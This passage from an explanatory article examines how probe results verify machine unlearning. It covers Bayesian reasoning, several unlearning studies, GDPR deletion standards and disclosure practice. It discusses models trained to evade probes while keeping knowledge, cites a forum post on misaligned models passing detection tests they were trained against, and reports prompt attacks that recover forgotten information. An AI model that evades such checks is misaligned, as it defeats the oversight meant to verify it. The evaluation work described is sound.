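| Original | 0.738 | 0.820 | 0.854 |
| Trained against the first classifier | 0.324 | 0.423 | 0.703 |
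| Trained against the watermark score | 0.376 | 0.481 | 0.772 |

The score fell by 56% on the training classifier, 48% on the second classifier and 18% on the watermark. This looks like what would happen if the model had partly learned to lower the training classifier's score without unlearning. But training against the watermark lowered the watermark score even less, so that score may be hard to change. The scores also varied considerably between the three runs. Lu and colleagues conclude that the unlearning is genuine, which the second classifier's result supports better than the watermark's does.

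A low attribution score does not by itself show that unlearning succeeded. Gradient ascent scored 0.013, much lower than DareU, because it produced only gibberish. Lu and colleagues' comparison of average attribution scores leaves out the retrained reference, so it is unclear how low the score should be. Their comparison of answers is more informative. On paraphrased questions, overlap with the correct answers was 0.522 for the original model, 0.321 for DareU and 0.348 for the retrained reference. DareU also resisted relearning better than several other methods, though not as well as the retrained reference. Lu and colleagues report no test of what a probe could read from the hidden states.

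The last table compares these two methods with PRISM and PARS. Its third column lists checks close to the training target, and its fourth lists checks further from it.

| Method | Trained against | Close checks | Checks outside the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | A frozen network that reads one layer's average state and predicts whether the text is harmful | Distance from the same network's boundary | Questions about the books; relearning |
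| PARS | Linear decoders at four layers that write text | New decoders of the same form | Relearning; 64 sampled answers; prompt attacks |
| ERUF | An activation direction for each person; the person's name and facts | Name mentions; EL10; movement of hidden states | Questions without the name; a separate benchmark |
| DareU | A frozen classifier that attributes generated text to its owner | A second text classifier | Watermarks; paraphrased questions; relearning |

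## What a clean probe result is evidence of

### Two premises

A clean probe result supports the claim that knowledge is gone only as part of an argument with two premises:

1. **Measurement.** No probe in the family reads the knowledge from the unlearned model any better than from the retrained reference.
2. **Detection.** If the model still had the knowledge, some probe in the family would read it better than that.

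If both premises are true, the model no longer has the knowledge. A developer can check the measurement premise by refitting the family of probes on the unlearned model with plenty of examples.

The detection premise is harder to check, since the developer would need another way to know whether the model kept the knowledge. The evidence for it comes from other models. The probe family recovers the answers from the original model, which has them, and recovers much less from the retrained reference, which never learned them. This evidence is reasonable as long as the unlearned model stores its knowledge in much the same way as the original.

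Training against the probe family removes this support but leaves the measurement premise true. Suppose training recodes an answer as the product of two coordinates, the form that logistic regression failed to detect earlier. The measurement premise is true for logistic regression, but the detection premise is false because the model still has the answer. Measuring again with more data would give the same clean result.

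### The argument in probabilities

The detection premise is rarely certain, so it helps to put numbers on it. The ones below are illustrative. Let $R$ mean that unlearning removed the knowledge, $K$ that the model kept it, and $C$ that the probe result is clean. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(C\mid R)\,P(R)+P(C\mid K)\,P(K)}.$$

Start with a 50% belief in removal, and suppose that a model without the knowledge gives a clean result 95% of the time.

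| Evidence | Clean if removed | Clean if kept | Belief in removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result, family not used in training | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Clean result, family used in training | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| The same, plus a clean result from an independent held-out family | 90% | 16% | 85% |

Training against the probe raises the share of knowledge-keeping models that pass it from 10% to 80%, so a clean result then raises the probability that the knowledge is gone by only four points. In the last row, 95% of models without the knowledge and 20% of those that kept it also pass the held-out family, so the chance of passing both tests is $0.95\times0.95$ for a model without the knowledge and $0.80\times0.20$ for one that kept it.

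That multiplication assumes the two families fail independently. If a model that fools the training family also fools the held-out one 60% of the time, belief reaches only 65%. If the two families always agree, belief stays at 54%. A developer can estimate the overlap by training models against one family, making sure they keep the knowledge, and counting how often each of the other families misses it.

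*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post about tests for AI systems with unintended goals, uses similar arithmetic. It starts from a 10% chance that a new model is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others. If developers use the test only to discard models that fail, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they add the test to the training loss and the test is easy to get around, the post's estimate stays near 10%, but this is a guess about training and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

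A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test can also change how many models turn out aligned. Similarly, training against probes might remove knowledge more often, in which case the starting belief should be higher than 50%. But the starting belief would have to be 89% for a clean result to justify the 90% belief in the first row, so nearly all of that confidence would come from trust in the method rather than from the probe result. The mixed results for PARS are only modest evidence that training against probes removes knowledge more often.

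### Why a positive result keeps its force

If a probe recovers answers the model was supposed to forget better than it should, that refutes the measurement premise, and the detection premise no longer matters. The auditor only has to show that a probe would rarely do this well if the knowledge were gone.

In the example, a model without the knowledge gives a positive reading 5% of the time. Before training against the probe, a model with the knowledge gives a positive reading 90% of the time, so a positive reading raises the probability that knowledge remains from 50% to 95%. After training, a model with the knowledge gives a positive reading only 20% of the time, and a positive reading raises the probability to 80%. The auditor can make up the difference by reducing false alarms, for instance with more test questions and several retrained references. If the false alarm rate falls to 1%,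 a positive reading again raises the probability to 95%.

The same effort does little to strengthen a clean result as evidence of removal. Even if every model without the knowledge passed the test, a clean result would raise belief in removal only to 56%, because 80% of the models that kept the knowledge would also pass.

All of this applies to probes that predict answers, and not to ones that merely recognise forget-set texts.

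### Clean does not mean chance

The clean level for a probe can be well above random guessing, as the full results of *Erased, but Not Gone*, the June 2026 study of image classifiers, show. The researchers unlearned one of ten classes, airplanes, then fitted a new linear layer to each model's hidden states using the labels of all ten classes. Random guessing would identify 10% of the airplanes.

| Model | Airplanes identified | Accuracy on other classes |
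|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The retrained model had learned features for telling birds, ships and trucks apart, and some of these evidently help with airplanes too. An auditor who demanded 10% would fail even this model. Four of the unlearned models scored between 70% and 83%, so airplanes were much easier to identify from their hidden states than from the retrained model's. Boundary Shrink and UNSIR came closer to the retrained model's score but reduced accuracy on the other classes, severely in UNSIR's case.

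SCRUB matched the reference almost exactly on this probe but failed the study's other comparisons. For the classes the model was supposed to keep, SCRUB and retraining moved the average hidden state in different directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.28, compared with 0.54 for another retrained model. SCRUB therefore did not reproduce retraining, but this doesn't show that the model retained information about what airplanes look like, since hidden states can differ from the reference for many reasons.

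*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests in vertical federated learning, where several organisations hold different parts of each example and send hidden states to another that holds the labels. The probe predicted whether an example belonged to the forgotten class. On six of the seven datasets, its accuracy on retrained models was between 54% and 83%. On the seventh, which contains simple handwritten digits, its accuracy was above 97% on nearly every model, so it couldn't separate good unlearning from bad.

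The largest failure among models that looked successful was on chest X-rays. A method called Boundary Unlearning reduced the model's own accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the probe still reached 94.7%, 15.4 points above the retrained reference.

Probe readings below the reference mostly came from broken models. On the same X-rays, another method gave a reading 9.4 points below the reference, but accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 34.3%, compared with 92.8% after retraining. Longer training can also close the gap by damaging the model. On a set of everyday photographs, Boundary Unlearning's gap shrank from 4.4 points after one pass through the data to 0.6 after twenty. An auditor who looked only at the probe would have preferred the model trained for twenty passes, even though accuracy on the other classes had fallen from 79.2% to 21.8%.

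The retrained model's reference score also depends on the probe. When Yu and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on those photographs, the retrained model's score rose from 83.3% to 86.7%, while Boundary Unlearning's fell from 88.1% to 87.1%, narrowing the gap from 4.8 points to 0.4. The network's lower score on Boundary Unlearning must reflect how the researchers fitted it, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that the extra information was absent.

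Yu and colleagues also unlearned random individual examples instead of whole classes. The probe then scored about 50% on every model, including models that had only been trained further on the remaining data. They conclude that linear probes can't verify this kind of unlearning. Because every model passes the test, Bayes' rule implies that passing shouldn't change our estimate of whether a model has unlearned the examples.

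Matching even a well-chosen reference doesn't prove that unlearning worked. Yu and colleagues would certify a model whose readings are close enough to the reference on all their measures. *Erased, but Not Gone* draws a one-sided conclusion from its ten retrained models. A reading outside their range shows that unlearning differs from retraining, while a reading inside it means only that the test found no difference. The one-sided rule is better because any set of measures leaves out most of what a decoder could use.

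### Four claims about removal

Developers often say that knowledge is "gone" when their evidence supports only a narrower claim. Four claims are possible, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| This probe family can't read the knowledge | A clean result from refitted probes | Another family can read it |
| No feasible decoder can read it | Failed attempts with many held-out families | Someone later builds a better decoder |
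| These hidden states don't contain it | An argument that covers every decoder | It appears at other layers or for other prompts |
| The weights don't contain it | Retraining, or a proof that the method is equivalent | Another copy of the model still has it |

A good probe experiment can establish a claim about one family of decoders, which is a claim about usable information. A broader claim covers every feasible decoder, meaning any that a realistic opponent could build with the time, data and computing power available. No experiment can try them all, so the evidence for the broader claim comes from failed attempts and gets stronger as those attempts become more varied.

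Hidden states can contain an answer that no feasible decoder can read, just as encrypted text contains a message that can't feasibly be read without the key. Here too, the unlearned model should be judged against the retrained reference, by whether its states contain more information about the answer than the reference's would.

Relearning tests give some evidence about what the weights still contain. *Erased, but Not Gone* fine-tuned its models on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the passes through the data until accuracy on that class reached 90%. Seven of ten retrained models reached 90%, in 44 to 48 passes. SSD needed 25 to 35 passes and kept more of its accuracy on other classes, so it had probably retained something useful.

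Two other results are harder to interpret. SCRUB recovered in only 4 or 5 passes, but its accuracy on the other classes was then zero, as it would be if the model classified everything as an airplane. Amnesiac did not recover within the limit, although a linear probe had identified 74.7% of the airplanes from its hidden states. A model can therefore pass either the relearning test or the probe test and still fail the other.

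### Limiting misuse

A developer who wants to stop a model from helping with weapons has a reason to settle for "no feasible decoder". If recovering the model's knowledge of virology takes more skill and money than learning it from published papers, removing the last traces would protect nobody. People who use a model through a website can't see its hidden states, so a developer who keeps the weights private may need only a claim about what prompts can elicit.

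The argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download. Someone with the weights can change the hidden states by fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger did to recover most of the lost accuracy. The developer of such a model has to consider every feasible attack, not just decoders that read the existing hidden states. The developer also can't withdraw the weights when attacks improve.

Prompting alone can recover information that a model appears to have forgotten. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty et al., 2026) tested four unlearning methods on TOFU. Several scored above 0.91 on a measure of how closely a model's behavior on forgotten questions resembles that of the retrained reference. When a second language model wrote and revised prompts to draw out the answers, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses revealed forgotten information, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning.

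These rates come from an automatic judge, which agreed with a human check in seven of ten cases, and some of the leaks may be lucky guesses. Still, the unlearned models' rates were close to the unprotected model's. "No feasible decoder" can be a sensible goal for private weights if the developer keeps testing it, but it covers too little for public weights.

### Honouring a deletion request

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what this requires of a trained model. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that anonymising the data is enough, because anonymous data is no longer personal data. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) holds that the organisation must also remove the data's influence from the weights of its models.

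*Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dispute over retraining. One group of scholars argues that the law entitles people to full retraining, since no other method has a theoretical guarantee. CNIL, France's data protection authority, holds that an organisation may in principle refuse to retrain because of the high cost.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in 2024. It says that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data (EDPB, 2024). This covers both queries and direct extraction from the model, by any means someone is reasonably likely to use. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can reach. The EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026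 on Anonymisation* (2026), likewise allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another.

This standard favours the view that feasible recovery is what matters, because it doesn't require every trace of influence to disappear. But it does require far more than a clean probe. It includes attacks on the weights, and the opinion warns that passing known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It also protects each person, while a probe's accuracy is usually an average. Suppose a probe recovers details about 990 people at the reference level of 38% and details about ten others perfectly. The average is 38.6%, which looks clean even though the unlearning failed completely for those ten people.

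A request also usually concerns particular records, and Yu and colleagues found their probe uninformative at that level. Even successful unlearning can create a new risk. Graßhoff and colleagues cite attacks that recovered the deleted data with high confidence by comparing a model before and after unlearning. A probe fitted only to the model after unlearning would miss this risk.

### What to disclose

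An organisation that claims to have deleted something should be able to show it. McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose*, a law firm's account of the EDPB's review of erasure practices, says that organisations should verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it. For approximate unlearning, according to Graßhoff and colleagues, no standard way to do so exists. Until there is one, a report of a probe result should include at least the following:

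- **The probe's part in training.** The report should say whether the family, or a close relative, contributed to the loss or to the choice of model. It should also give the number of models the developer tried, because a long series of failures before one clean result suggests that the method seldom works.
- **What the probe read.** This means its form, label, layers, token positions and prompts, and whether the developer refitted it after unlearning.
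- **The comparison.** The same probe needs a score on the original model and on several retrained references. If no reference exists, the report should explain what stands in for one.
- **The margin of error.** With 100 independent test questions per model and accuracy near 40%, a gap between two models has to be about 14 points to be statistically significant. With 2,000 questions, 3 points are enough. Results for the worst-protected people or facts belong here as well.
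- **Sensitivity.** This is how often the family detects knowledge that is known to be present.
- **Other tests.** The report should list every held-out family and relearning test, including those that found something.
- **The model and the date.** Other developers may already have built on an earlier version, and a clean result for the new one says nothing about theirs.

Sensitivity is probably the easiest item to leave out. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test's sensitivity is 60% than if it is 99%. In the example above, which starts with a 50% belief in removal, a clean result raises that belief to 70% with the weaker test and to 99% with the stronger one.

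The developer has to measure the probe's sensitivity on models like the one being tested. For a probe used in training, this could mean training other models to evade the same probe while still answering the questions correctly. These models have the knowledge, so the share that pass the probe estimates how often training can make it miss knowledge. The estimate may not carry over exactly, because a model trained to keep answering may hide knowledge differently from one trained to stop answering.

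In its opinion, the EDPB asks for much of the same information, including who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, adds that organisations should repeat their assessments because AI agents are expected to make identifying people quicker and cheaper.

A few sentences can cover the essentials of a probe result, as in this example with invented figures: "We fitted a new logistic regression probe to layer 20, and had not used this family of probes in training or selection. Its accuracy on 2,000 unseen questions was 39%, against 37% to 41% for five retrained models and 70% for the original. It detected the knowledge in nine of ten test models that we knew had kept it."
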